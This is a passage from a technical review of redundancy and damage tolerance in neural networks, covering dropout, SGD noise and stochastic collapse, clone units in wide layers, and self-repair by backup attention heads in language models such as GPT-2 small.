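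Like dropout's penalty, this penalty is smaller when the network spreads its weight over several inputs that carry the same value, so it again has no complete second copy. But spreading the weight helps only if the noise in those inputs is independent. If an augmentation brightens the whole image and raises all those inputs by the same amount, the output changes just as much however the network divides the weight.

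Dropout can also be described as data augmentation. Bouthillier, Konda and colleagues (2015), in *Dropout as data augmentation*, translated dropout noise inside a network into altered inputs. A network trained on those inputs without dropout gave similar results. This suggests that much of dropout's benefit for accuracy could come from more varied examples rather than from training with units missing. It doesn't show that the two networks would tolerate damage equally well.

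*Deep Augmentation* (2023) used dropout to create altered versions of examples for contrastive learning, where a network learns to give similar outputs for versions of the same example. Dropout helped most in the deeper layers, though this pattern reversed in tasks with labels. Other alterations could match dropout, so its usefulness as augmentation doesn't depend on anything unique to removing units.

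### From features to units

A more basic limitation is that the loss under augmentation doesn't favor redundant units, because it depends only on the network's output for each altered image. Two networks that compute the same function, one with a spare copy of every unit and one without, have the same loss under any augmentation but different losses under dropout.

Augmentation can therefore affect internal redundancy only indirectly, through the function it favors or the path that training takes. For example, in Allen-Zhu and Li's account, units that begin slightly better matched to wheels become wheel detectors and others become headlight detectors, so a network that learns both features may also gain separate units for them. But in Oh and Yun's network, one filter detects every feature of its label, so learning more features adds no units.

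Allen-Zhu and Li found redundant information inside trained networks. They took the output of an intermediate layer, kept only some of its channels (groups of units that apply the same filter across the image), and trained a new network on what remained. Keeping an eighth of 160 channels reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 only from 81.2 to 80.1 per cent. In a narrower network, keeping a quarter of 32 channels reduced it from 70.5 to 63.3 per cent. Because they trained a new network each time, the test shows what information the channels contain, but not whether the original later layers could have worked with only the channels that were kept.

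Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, compared the units of networks trained with and without augmentation. They estimated how many units they could remove at random before a fifth of the network's answers changed, and how many were redundant, meaning a linear combination of other units' outputs could reproduce theirs. They tested AlexNet, an image network, on CIFAR-10 at widths from a quarter to four times its usual size. Data augmentation, dropout and weight decay, separately or together, had only modest effects on how the numbers of removable and redundant units grew with width. The variance of the starting weights had a larger effect and changed the balance between the two.

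Casper and colleagues needed both measures because a network can contain two copies of a unit and still depend on both. Suppose two units both output 1, and the next layer multiplies them by 10.5 and −9.5. The total is 1, but removing the first unit changes it to −9.5, and removing the second changes it to 10.5. Like the eigenvalue test, their linear measure would miss the kind of redundancy found in Hamming's code.

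Augmentation can nevertheless change a network's internal organisation substantially. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) studied transformers whose attention heads move information between image patches. Adding CutMix reduced the attention distance of the most local head from 0.316 to 0.021. AutoAugment, a different augmentation method, had no such effect, although both raised accuracy from 48.5 to about 55 per cent.

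This is good evidence that CutMix changes how information moves through the network, and that measuring accuracy alone can miss the change. But local heads aren't necessarily redundant. If two heads attend to different parts of a car, each may be enough to identify it, or the network may need both. Ablating such heads jointly in networks trained with and without CutMix could show which is true.

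## Does the noise of SGD produce redundancy?

SGD noise can make some units in a layer nearly identical, but there is no good evidence that this helps a network keep working when it loses a unit. Wide networks tolerate a lot of damage for reasons that have little to do with noise, and the main experiments don't separate this tolerance from any that noise adds.

### The size and shape of the noise

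At each step, SGD moves a weight by its estimated gradient times the learning rate η. If the gradient of a single example has variance σ², the average over a batch of B examples has variance σ²/B, so each step adds a random error with variance η²σ²/B to the weight. A higher learning rate also covers the same ground in fewer steps. Over T/η steps, the errors add up to a variance of about

(T/η) × η²σ²/B = Tσ² × η/B.

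The ratio η/B therefore sets the amount of noise, so halving the batch size should have about the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

The variance σ² differs between weights and changes during training. For a unit with output h and outgoing weight a, the gradient for a is proportional to h, and the gradients for the incoming weights are proportional to a, so the unit receives little noise if h or a is close to zero. With a squared-error loss, all these gradients are also proportional to the network's error, so SGD noise stops once the network fits every training example exactly. Dropout continues to remove units even then.

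The noise in different weights is also correlated, because an unusual example in a batch moves all the weights that contributed to the network's output for it. SGD noise therefore shifts many weights by small, correlated amounts, unlike noise that makes units fail independently.

### Flat minima

The usual argument that SGD noise makes networks robust is based on the curvature of the loss. Moving a weight a small distance δ from a minimum raises the loss by about ½cδ², where c is the curvature in that direction. A weight that fluctuates around the minimum with variance s² therefore raises the average loss by about ½cs², so noise favours flat minima, where c is small. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, so the network should be robust.

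The claim that noise favours flat minima has reasonable support. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin et al., 2023) reviews several studies of it. One treats SGD as descending a smoothed version of the loss, which lets it escape narrow valleys. Another found that the noise near a minimum is strongest in the directions of high curvature, which links the rate of escape to flatness. But randomness may not be essential. According to the same review, gradient descent on the whole training set can match SGD's performance if the loss includes an explicit penalty on the size of the gradient.

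However, flatness is a poor predictor of what happens when a network loses a unit. Suppose a network has one linear unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1. A second network computes the same function with 100 units whose weights are all 0.1, so each contributes 0.01 to the output. For an input of 1, the slope of the output with respect to a weight equals the other weight of the same unit. The squared slopes add up to 1² + 1² = 2 in the first network and 200 × 0.1² = 2 in the second. With a squared-error loss, the curvature depends only on this sum, so the two minima are equally flat. If every weight changes at random by about 0.01, the output of either network moves by about 0.014. But if each network loses one unit, the first network's output falls from 1 to 0, while the second's falls only to 0.99.

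In this example, a preference for flat minima gives no reason to choose the network with 100 units.

Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* that tolerance of small changes does imply tolerance of missing units under further conditions. The proof assumes noise stability, meaning that small random changes to a layer's output have little effect on later layers. The further conditions are that layers are wide and that no unit dominates. If 10,000 units have outputs of equal size, each output is a hundredth of the Euclidean length of the layer's output vector, and the theorem requires the largest output to stay within a constant multiple of that fraction. The bound on the damage then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width. The network with a single unit fails both further conditions,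 and the extreme values in BERT-family models suggest that large transformers may fail the second.

Kuditipudi and colleagues observe that noise stability appears in many kinds of network without dropout or any other deliberate noise. They add that small batches are also a source of noise, so this observation doesn't settle whether SGD noise is the cause.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) tested two kinds of damage in networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division. The loss stayed stable when the researchers multiplied every weight in a group of units by a random factor, typically between about 0.8 and 1.25. In a separate test, they deleted units. Accuracy fell only a little when they removed either of two groups of four units that made only fine adjustments, but this may only mean that those units were unimportant.

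### How noise can make units identical

Chen and colleagues describe a more direct route from SGD noise to redundancy, which they call stochastic collapse. It involves two arrangements of weights that SGD can enter but can't leave. In the first, two units in the same layer have identical biases, incoming weights and outgoing weights. Every example gives them the same gradient, so they stay identical whichever batches SGD draws. In the second, a unit's weights and bias are all zero, and its activation function turns zero into zero. Its outgoing weights receive no gradient because its output is zero, and its incoming weights receive none because its outgoing weights are zero.

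Noise can pull the weights towards these arrangements. Let x be the difference between corresponding weights of two nearly identical units. Noise can't separate the units when x is zero, and when x is close to zero, noise changes it by an amount roughly proportional to x. As a simple model, suppose each step multiplies x by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average of x over all sequences of steps never changes. But one rise and one fall together multiply x by 0.75, so after ten of each, x is below 6 per cent of its starting value. A few sequences with many rises keep the average up, while x shrinks towards zero in nearly all the others.

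The loss may push the units apart at the same time. If it makes x grow at a rate μ, and the noise has strength ζ, the logarithm of x changes at an average rate of

μ − ζ²/2.

The units become identical if ζ² is greater than 2μ, even if different units would give a lower loss. Chen and colleagues simulated a single weight whose loss has two minima, one on each side of a local maximum at zero. They set μ to 1.5, which gives a critical noise strength of about 1.73. The weight stayed near one of the minima when the noise strength was 0.1, but at 2.5 it collapsed to zero, where the loss is higher than at either minimum.

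The same mechanism removes weak signals. For linear networks, under assumptions about the data and the starting weights, Chen and colleagues proved that noise prevents the network from learning components weaker than ηζ²/2. Dropout also removes weak components, but by adding a penalty to the loss that training minimises, whereas stochastic collapse can happen even when it makes the training loss worse.

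### Collapse in image networks

Chen and colleagues then looked for collapse in two standard image networks, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They compared the weights of every pair of units in a layer and found that several layers contained large clusters of units with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. In VGG-16, the share of independent units dropped sharply where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512, which suggests that collapse was removing capacity the network didn't need.

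Training at a higher learning rate, or for longer at a high rate, usually left networks with fewer independent units. Training loss and accuracy on new images had levelled off after 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. But when the researchers extended this phase to as many as 40,000 steps before lowering the rate to 0.01, the networks had fewer independent units and ended with higher accuracy.

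These results fit the theory, but they don't establish that SGD noise is the cause. If it were, smaller batches should have had the same effect as higher learning rates. Instead, changing the batch size affected the number of independent units in complicated ways. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be because SGD draws its examples without replacement, or because random data augmentation adds its own noise.

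Weight decay is another possible explanation. All the image networks were trained with it, and at each step it shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times 0.0005. Over 100,000 steps, this alone would reduce a weight to 61 per cent of its value at a learning rate of 0.01, and to 0.7 per cent at 0.1. Momentum, also used in training, makes the shrinkage stronger. When the loss doesn't depend on a difference between two units, weight decay removes that difference even without noise, and does so faster at a higher learning rate.

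Chen and colleagues avoided that problem in a further experiment by keeping the learning rate fixed and giving a random share of the examples in each batch the wrong label. Networks trained with more wrong labels ended up with fewer independent units. This is better evidence that noise causes collapse, but the wrong labels are an added source of noise, and ordinary SGD noise may be too weak or have the wrong shape to cause collapse.

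### Redundancy or waste?

Suppose two units have identical incoming weights and constants, so they both output h, and their outgoing weights to a unit in the next layer are a and b. Together they contribute

ah + bh = (a + b)h.

A single unit with outgoing weight a + b would contribute the same, so the pair counts as one unit of capacity. But if the first unit is lost, bh remains, which is a fraction b/(a + b) of the signal. With a = 3 and b = 1, losing the first unit leaves a quarter of the signal and losing the second leaves three quarters. In stochastic collapse the outgoing weights also become equal, so losing either unit leaves half the signal. They become equal because the gradient for a unit's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight, so if a and b differed, further training would usually make the incoming weights differ too.

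Whether half of the signal is enough depends on the score of the best wrong answer. Suppose the pair gives the right answer a score of 10, and losing one unit reduces it to 5. The network still answers correctly if the best wrong answer scores 4, but not if it scores 6.

As with the four units that shared a value under dropout, the layer stores h redundantly, but the next layer doesn't correct the error. SGD noise doesn't train it to, because both units are present in every training pass, and the second unit is unused capacity during training.

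Units that collapse to zero are more clearly wasted. Suppose 100 units share a function equally, so losing any one of them removes 1 per cent of the output. If 90 collapse to zero and the other ten take over their share, removing a random unit has no effect nine times out of ten, but otherwise removes 10 per cent of the output. The average loss is still 1 per cent, but the average squared loss is ten times larger. The network is easier to compress, yet it depends more heavily on each unit that still works. Chen and colleagues' count of independent units falls in both kinds of collapse, so a lower count can accompany either more or less tolerance of damage. They measured weights and accuracy, but not the effect of removing units.

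### Tolerance that comes from width

Wide networks can lose many units without much increase in loss, even when they are trained without deliberate noise. Kuditipudi and colleagues call a network dropout stable if half of the units in each layer can be set to zero, and the others rescaled, without raising the loss much. They introduced this idea to explain why low-loss paths connect separately trained networks. If half of a network's units are enough to keep the loss low, the weights of the other half can gradually change to those of a different solution.

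Their definition requires only one suitable set of units to exist. A network in which half of the units are always zero satisfies it, though losing one of the others might be disastrous. Shevchenko and Mondelli proved a stronger version in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. It applies to any set of units, as long as the choice of set doesn't depend on the trained weights. For a network with one hidden layer, if M units remain and their outputs are rescaled, the loss changes by at most a constant times

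√(log M / M),

plus a term that grows with the learning rate. The first term is 0.12 for 400 remaining units and 0.07 for 1,600. The total number of units before the damage doesn't appear in it.

This works like an opinion poll, whose precision depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the population. In a very wide network of this kind, the units behave almost like independent draws from one distribution, and the output is their average, so any large sample of units gives nearly the same output. SGD noise doesn't produce this tolerance. The noise grows with the learning rate, and in the proof a higher learning rate only weakens the guarantee.

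The experiments are consistent with this account. With 3,200 units per hidden layer, removing half of them raised the error from under 2 per cent to about 3 per cent on handwritten digits, and from under 14 per cent to under 16 per cent on CIFAR-10. Shevchenko and Mondelli also measured how much removing units changed the loss before training, partway through and at the end, and found that the change depended only mildly on the stage. So a network can be dropout stable before it has learned anything, and that stability can't come from SGD noise because SGD hasn't yet taken a step.

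This is the second arrangement from the first section, in which many units contribute small shares. The rescaling also has to come from outside, because a network that loses half of its units doesn't double the outputs of the rest by itself.

### Copies in wide layers

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, took networks whose last hidden layer had 512 or 1,024 units, kept a random subset of those units, and set the rest to zero without rescaling or retraining anything. They repeated this with 500 random subsets of each size. Classifying nearly all the training images correctly took about 50 units for telling odd digits from even ones, about 100 for CIFAR-10, and about 200 for CIFAR-100. Rescaling matters less in the last hidden layer because losing random units there tends to shrink all the output scores together,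 so the highest score stays highest.

Doimo and colleagues call a subset of at least this size a clone. It takes 50 to 200 units together to represent everything the task needs, so a clone is a group of units, not a copy of a single one. A weighted sum of one clone's outputs can reconstruct the output of every other unit in the layer almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors look like independent noise. The layer of 1,024 units therefore contained about five overlapping sources of the same information, and the original output weights worked with any of them. This is among the best evidence of redundancy in an ordinary trained network, because it shows that the network can use the repeated information as well as store it.

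The networks had no dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for this kind of redundancy. But the clones did not appear when the researchers trained the same CIFAR-10 network without weight decay, or in networks that failed to fit all their training data. For ImageNet, Doimo and colleagues widened the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, a standard image network, to 8,192 units. The network still misclassified about 8 per cent of its training images, and even half of the layer could not replace the whole layer. A harder task leaves less capacity for copies, as the four-unit example for dropout would suggest.

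How few units the last hidden layer needs seems to depend more on the spare capacity of the whole network than on that layer's own width. When the researchers widened only the last hidden layer of a narrow network, its error on new images hardly changed. When they instead widened the earlier layers and kept the last one at 128 units, 16 of those units chosen at random were enough to fit the training set.

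The role of weight decay is less clear. In the linear case, it doesn't favour copies over a single unit. It may instead shrink features that are unique to each unit and don't help with the answer, so that the features the units share stand out.

Doimo and colleagues varied the weight decay but not the batch size or learning rate, so SGD noise was present in all their networks and its effect remains unknown. On CIFAR-10, the differences between subsets became steadily more random over the first 160 passes through the training data. The clones then finished fitting the training images over the next 20 passes, when the learning rate was less than a tenth of its starting value. This timing weakly suggests that at least the last stage doesn't require strong noise.

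### Diffused redundancy in pretrained networks

A related test measures how much information a random subset of units contains. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) used 30 networks already trained on large image collections. They kept random units from the last hidden layer and trained a new linear classifier on them for a different task. The table gives the share of units they could discard from four networks trained on ImageNet while keeping 90 per cent of the full layer's accuracy.

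| Network | Units in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

For CIFAR-10, each of these networks needs only about 100 to 200 units, although the widest layer is more than ten times as wide as the narrowest. We would expect this if the number of remaining units matters more than the number lost. The pattern is much weaker for CIFAR-100, where the networks need about 190 to 1,000 units.

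The figures for ResNet50 need not conflict with Doimo and colleagues' failure to find clones in ImageNet networks, because Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier for each subset of units, accepted a loss of a tenth of the accuracy, and mostly used tasks with fewer classes. Their result shows that the information is widely spread, whereas Doimo and colleagues tested whether the original network could still use it. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, the redundancy also depended on width. When ResNet50 had only eight units in its last hidden layer, the new classifier needed about 90 per cent of them.

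Nanda and colleagues expected dropout to increase this redundancy. They trained versions of ResNet50 with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 in the last hidden layer and found almost no effect. Dropout could still help the original classifier cope with missing units, which their test doesn't measure. Even so, the result counts against the idea that training noise is the main source of redundant information in wide layers. Adversarial training, which alters each image to mislead the network, did increase the redundancy.

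Average accuracy also hides part of the damage. As Nanda and colleagues discarded more units, accuracy fell much further for some classes than for others, so a network that keeps 90 per cent of its average accuracy may have lost most of its ability to recognise a few kinds of object.

### Batch size, learning rate and ablation

An experiment to isolate the effect of SGD noise would have to vary the batch size or learning rate and then remove units from the trained networks. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that does this.

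*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) compared batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 and found that small batches were more "robust", meaning that a poor choice of learning rate or other training settings did less harm to the final loss. This is a property of the training procedure and is not evidence about whether the finished model would still work after losing a unit.

Batches can also influence a network through effects other than random noise. *Dynamical Batching* (2026) used a fixed schedule to vary how many examples of each class a batch contained, so the mix of classes was not random. In a network with 50 hidden units that learned to separate three arms of a spiral, one schedule raised accuracy on new points from the baseline's 55.6 per cent to 94.9 per cent. The batch size affected which schedules worked, because it limited how far the mix could shift before some classes disappeared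 from a batch.

A useful experiment would therefore need to control total shrinkage as well as the ratio η/B. It could train copies of one network at several learning rates and batch sizes, adjust the weight decay to keep total shrinkage the same, and then ablate random units without retraining. If SGD noise produces the tolerance to damage, networks with the same η/B should be about equally tolerant, and those with a higher ratio should be more tolerant.

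## Do language models recover when a part fails?

When researchers remove an attention head or a whole attention layer from a language model, later components often make up for part of the loss. The recovery is rarely complete, and it varies from text to text. Backup components provide some of it, but in the best-studied case about half comes from components that nobody had identified as backups.

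### How GPT-2 small completes a name

That case is a simple task in GPT-2 small, an old model from 2019 with only 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave it unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the right word after "John gave a drink to" is "Mary". They measured success by the answer margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. The margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3 per cent of them. A margin of 3.56 makes the right name e^3.56, or about 35, times as probable as the wrong one.

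Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and traced most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice and record where. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John". Three heads called name movers then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

Two more heads attend to the right name but lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers keep the model from being too confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

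### Removing the name movers

To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average output over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names. The average still indicates that a name should come next, but not which name. Ablating all three name movers reduced the right answer's advantage by only 5 per cent, even though these heads contribute most of it.

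After the ablation, other heads contributed much more to the answer, and Wang and colleagues called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Only four of them closely resemble the name movers. Two attend equally to both names, one attends more to John, and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses. This is closer to what biologists call degeneracy than to redundancy, because some of the backup heads work differently from the heads they replace.

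In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how the contributions change. They used one sentence template and set the ablated outputs to zero, so their margins differ from those of Wang and colleagues. The table shows each group of heads' direct contribution to the margin.

| | Intact model | Without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
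| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Answer margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(The contributions don't add up to the margin, because other parts of the model, such as the MLP layers, also affect it.)

The name movers' direct effect was 2.52, but removing them caused a drop of only 0.28, so changes elsewhere in the model compensated for about 2.24, or 89 per cent. The eight backups account for only half of this compensation. The other half comes from the 133 remaining heads, whose total contribution changed from negative to positive. Part of that change is probably due to heads like the negative name movers, which have less to counteract once the name movers are removed.

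Joint ablation confirms that the name movers and the backups can compensate for each other. When Gong and colleagues removed the eleven heads one at a time, the losses added up to 0.67. Removing all eleven together caused a loss of 1.30, 1.9 times as much. The difference is slightly larger when each group is removed as a whole, because the loss was 0.28 for the three name movers and 0.30 for the eight backups, a total of 0.58. For random sets of eleven heads, the joint loss was about equal to the sum of the separate losses.

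Even with all eleven heads removed, the margin was 1.27, and the model chose the right name in 71 per cent of the sentences. The model can therefore often find the answer without the eight backups or the heads they back up.

### How to find a dormant backup

Researchers usually look for important components by ablating each one, or by calculating how fast the output would change if the component's output changed slightly. Gong and colleagues proved that a fully dormant backup can escape both methods. Let q be 1 when the name movers are present and 0 when they are missing, and let b be the output of the backup, which is normally 1. Suppose that together they add the following to the right name's score:

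q + (1 − q)b.

In the intact model, q is 1, so the total is 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating the backup head therefore doesn't change the total, and the slope of the total with respect to b is zero. Both results would be the same for a head that has nothing to do with the task. The results differ between the two heads only when q is 0, because the total then equals b.

Conditional co-ablation therefore measures every candidate head in two states of the model. The first step is to ablate the candidate alone and record how much each logit changes. The next is to ablate the name movers together and take the resulting logits as a new baseline. The last is to ablate the candidate as well and record the changes from that baseline. The candidate's score is

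(size of the changes without the name movers) − (size of the changes with them).

The size is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the variance or the model's predictions. Suppose the intact model gives two names a probability of one half each, and ablating a head lowers one name's logit by 0.2 without changing the other. The size is 0.01. If the same ablation lowers that logit by 2 when the name movers are missing, the size is 1, and the head scores 0.99. A head scores zero if ablating it has the same effect in both states, even if that effect is large.

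Gong and colleagues used this score to rank the 141 heads other than the name movers. They judged the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup from Wang and colleagues' list ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't on the list. Guessing would give 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard method using only the intact model. Ranking heads by the measurement without the name movers, without subtracting the intact model's measurement, gave 0.758. Still, only four of the eight listed backups were among the top eight heads, and six were among the top 20.

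The comparison with 0.665 overstates how well hidden the backups are. The proof covers methods that examine each head separately, but Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers across sentences. That ranking reached 0.93 without removing anything. The real backups also aren't fully dormant, because they contribute 0.57 in the intact model.

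Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers, which could also favour any method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to draw up a second list, of five heads that contribute weakly but attend and copy like name movers. Three of these were on the original list. Conditional co-ablation found the five heads with an AUC of 0.983. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the AUC for the original list fell to about 0.40. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

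### Do the backups carry the repair?

A head could become more active after an ablation without helping the model recover. To test for this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model, so the backups could not respond to the loss. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response does account for part of the recovery. Freezing the eight heads with the highest co-ablation scores lowered the margin by 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for eight random heads, though the results for random heads varied widely.

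The loss of 0.57 is only about half of the backups' 1.11 increase in direct contribution, which suggests that other components compensated for the freezing too.

A large loss in this test isn't enough to show that a head is a backup. Freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient method caused a loss of 1.36, though none of them was on the list of backups. One possible reason is that a frozen negative name mover suppresses the answer as strongly as before, when it would otherwise have suppressed it less.

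Normalisation is a simpler explanation for the backups' apparent response. GPT-2 divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before each component reads it, and again before computing the final logits. If an ablation reduces this measure from 10 to 8, every remaining contribution grows by a quarter, even if no head behaves differently.

Gong and colleagues repeated the ranking with these normalisation divisors fixed at their values from the intact model. The backup heads' measured effect still grew about 80 per cent as much, and the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983 because the other heads' effects now fell on average. Normalisation therefore explains some of the growth, but not why the backup heads stand out from the others.

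They also applied the method to eight other models, from six families, with between 160 million and 8 billion weights. No one had listed the backups in these models, so the researchers used a different task, in which a sequence of random tokens appears twice and the model must predict the second copy. Induction heads do much of the predicting by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it.

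The researchers removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten more heads with high co-ablation scores. In every model, this did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing the same four heads and ten random ones. But random heads are easy to beat. Removing the next ten induction heads did more damage than removing the ten high-scoring heads in three of the eight models, and the gradient method, which uses only the intact model, did about as well on average. The test shows that the chosen heads matter for the task, but they may already have mattered before the ablation.

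Gong and colleagues ran twelve more tests, with four kinds of removed heads, and compared each head's score with its contribution to the repair, as measured by freezing. The rank correlation was positive in eleven tests but averaged 0.12, so outside the name task the method only weakly predicts which heads contribute to the repair.

### When either path is enough

Backups are one example of a more general problem, which is that an explanation of a network can reproduce its behaviour and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues imagined a model with two identical circuits that feed into an OR operation, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Either circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour, so an explanation that includes only one of them looks perfect until someone damages that circuit in the model and the other keeps producing the same output.

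Similarly, on the name task, a simplified circuit without backups or negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, while the 26-head circuit came only within 0.46. Accuracy alone would therefore have favoured the simplified version. But when Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the simplified circuit and the full model, the full model performed much better, which showed that the circuit was missing important parts. Even the 26-head circuit is incomplete. A search for the ablations that best exposed its gaps found sets of heads whose removal made its margin differ from the full model's by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original margin.

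According to Gong and colleagues, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Hang Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard searches can miss OR-like paths and that combining two kinds of intervention recovers them. Noising damages one path in an intact model, while denoising restores one path in a damaged run. If two paths feed an OR, damaging one leaves the output at 1, so noising detects neither. When both are damaged, restoring either one changes the output from 0 to 1, so denoising detects both. The results are reversed for an AND, which needs both inputs.

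Denoising works well for duplicates that are always active, but it can miss a backup like the one in the first section's toy example. That backup outputs 0 in the intact model, so copying its output into a damaged run restores nothing. Conditional co-ablation avoids this problem by first removing the main components so that the backup can become active.

### Removing a whole attention layer

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in a larger model and on a different task. The model, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, had 7 billion weights and 32 layers and was trained without dropout. It had to complete 1,209 factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball).

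For each statement, the researchers first calculated each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top prediction by applying the model's final matrix to the layer's output, with the normalisation fixed at its value in the intact model. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different statement, let the rest of the model respond, and measured how far the logit fell. They repeated this with 15 replacement statements because the results varied considerably between replacements.

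For most statements and layers, the total loss was smaller than the direct effect. If later layers didn't compensate, it should have been at least as large, since the ablation also deprives them of information. McGrath and colleagues located the compensation by recalculating the direct effect of every later layer after the ablation. When they removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more, and the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

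The MLP layers near the end of the model normally lower the logit of the top prediction. When an attention layer that supported the prediction was missing, they lowered it less. This also raises the logit, but no component has to take over the missing layer's work.

In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, so removing a layer lowered the logit by about 30 per cent of that layer's direct effect. On average, compensation was incomplete for every attention layer after the thirteenth.

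Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where the size of the loss explained 92 per cent of the variance in the later layers' response. This figure does not measure how much of the loss the model recovered. Almost all of the response at that layer came from MLP layers lowering the prediction's score less than before, so this compensation was not one attention layer replacing another.

The method is also of little use for early layers. Removing these layers does a lot of damage, but they have almost no direct effect on the logits because later layers process their output first. Comparing the loss with the direct effect would miss any repair of the information that early layers supply.

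### Self-repair on ordinary text

The name task and the factual statements are narrow tests that researchers chose because the models do well on them. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether self-repair also occurs on general text when a model loses a single attention head. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was partial and noisy.

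The amount of self-repair is the difference between the head's direct effect and the actual loss. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is

0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

Later changes have compensated for 60 per cent of the head's contribution, and the remaining 0.2 is lost. An error-correcting code would have restored all of it, provided the damage was within what the code can correct.

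Because the repair is noisy, the same average repair can come from very different behaviour. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on each of two texts. On the first, ablation lowers the logit by the full 0.5, so there is no repair. On the second, the logit rises by 0.1, so the repair is 0.6, more than the head's direct effect. The average repair is again 0.3. A guarantee like the one minimum distance gives would have to hold for both texts.

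The calculation also doesn't show where the 0.3 came from. A backup component may have supplied it, an opposing component may have had a weaker effect, or normalisation may have enlarged the remaining contributions.

### Recovery from damaged text

A model with all its components intact may also have to work with damaged input. Garg and Beck (2026) studied this in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, using two small transformers they trained themselves and five existing language models.

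The small transformers had 4 or 10 layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. They had to continue number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8 or 2, 5, 3, 6, 4, 7. Garg and Beck trained them only on intact sequences, then replaced some of the numbers in new sequences with zeros, wrong numbers from the same range, or numbers from outside it. They never changed the number just before the one the model had to predict. The 10-layer model was 99.9 per cent accurate on intact sequences. When zeros replaced 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the numbers, its accuracy fell to 94.9, 67.0 and 22.6 per cent.

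The model therefore tolerated a kind of damage that was absent from its training. However, both small models used a dropout rate of 0.1, so their training included noise.

Much of the redundancy in this task is in the input. Two different sequences with constant steps can have the same number in at most one position, because two different straight lines cross at most once. For sequences of 40 numbers, this gives a minimum distance of 39, enough to correct 38 erasures or 19 wrong numbers. If zeros replace half of the numbers, the remaining 20 are far more than enough to work out the step. The other kinds of sequence can also be recovered from very few numbers once the rule is known. So at 50 per cent corruption, the model failed on most sequences even though the answer was still recoverable.

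A zero in such a sequence resembles an erasure because it stands out, while a wrong number from the same range is closer to a flip. Garg and Beck trained a simple classifier to tell from the first layer's output whether a sequence was damaged. Its AUC was 0.98 for zeros but only 0.60 for wrong numbers from the same range. In later layers, the AUC for these wrong numbers rose to about 0.8.

Garg and Beck looked for where the recovery happens by running a damaged sequence through the model and copying in values from the intact run at selected positions. In the first layer, copying values at a damaged position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as copying them at an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, copying at the undamaged positions had the larger effect, and near the final layer almost all of the effect came from the position where the model makes its prediction.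 The effect also moved from damaged to undamaged positions in the existing language models, but the depth at which it moved varied with the task.

The effect at the damaged positions could fade because the model repairs them early on, or because later layers have already taken the information they use from those positions and no longer read them. When the 10-layer model answered correctly, its internal state at the prediction position pointed in nearly the same direction as in the intact run at every layer, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. In the successful cases, the error apparently never had much influence on the prediction, which suggests that the model tolerated the error rather than correcting a wrong value.

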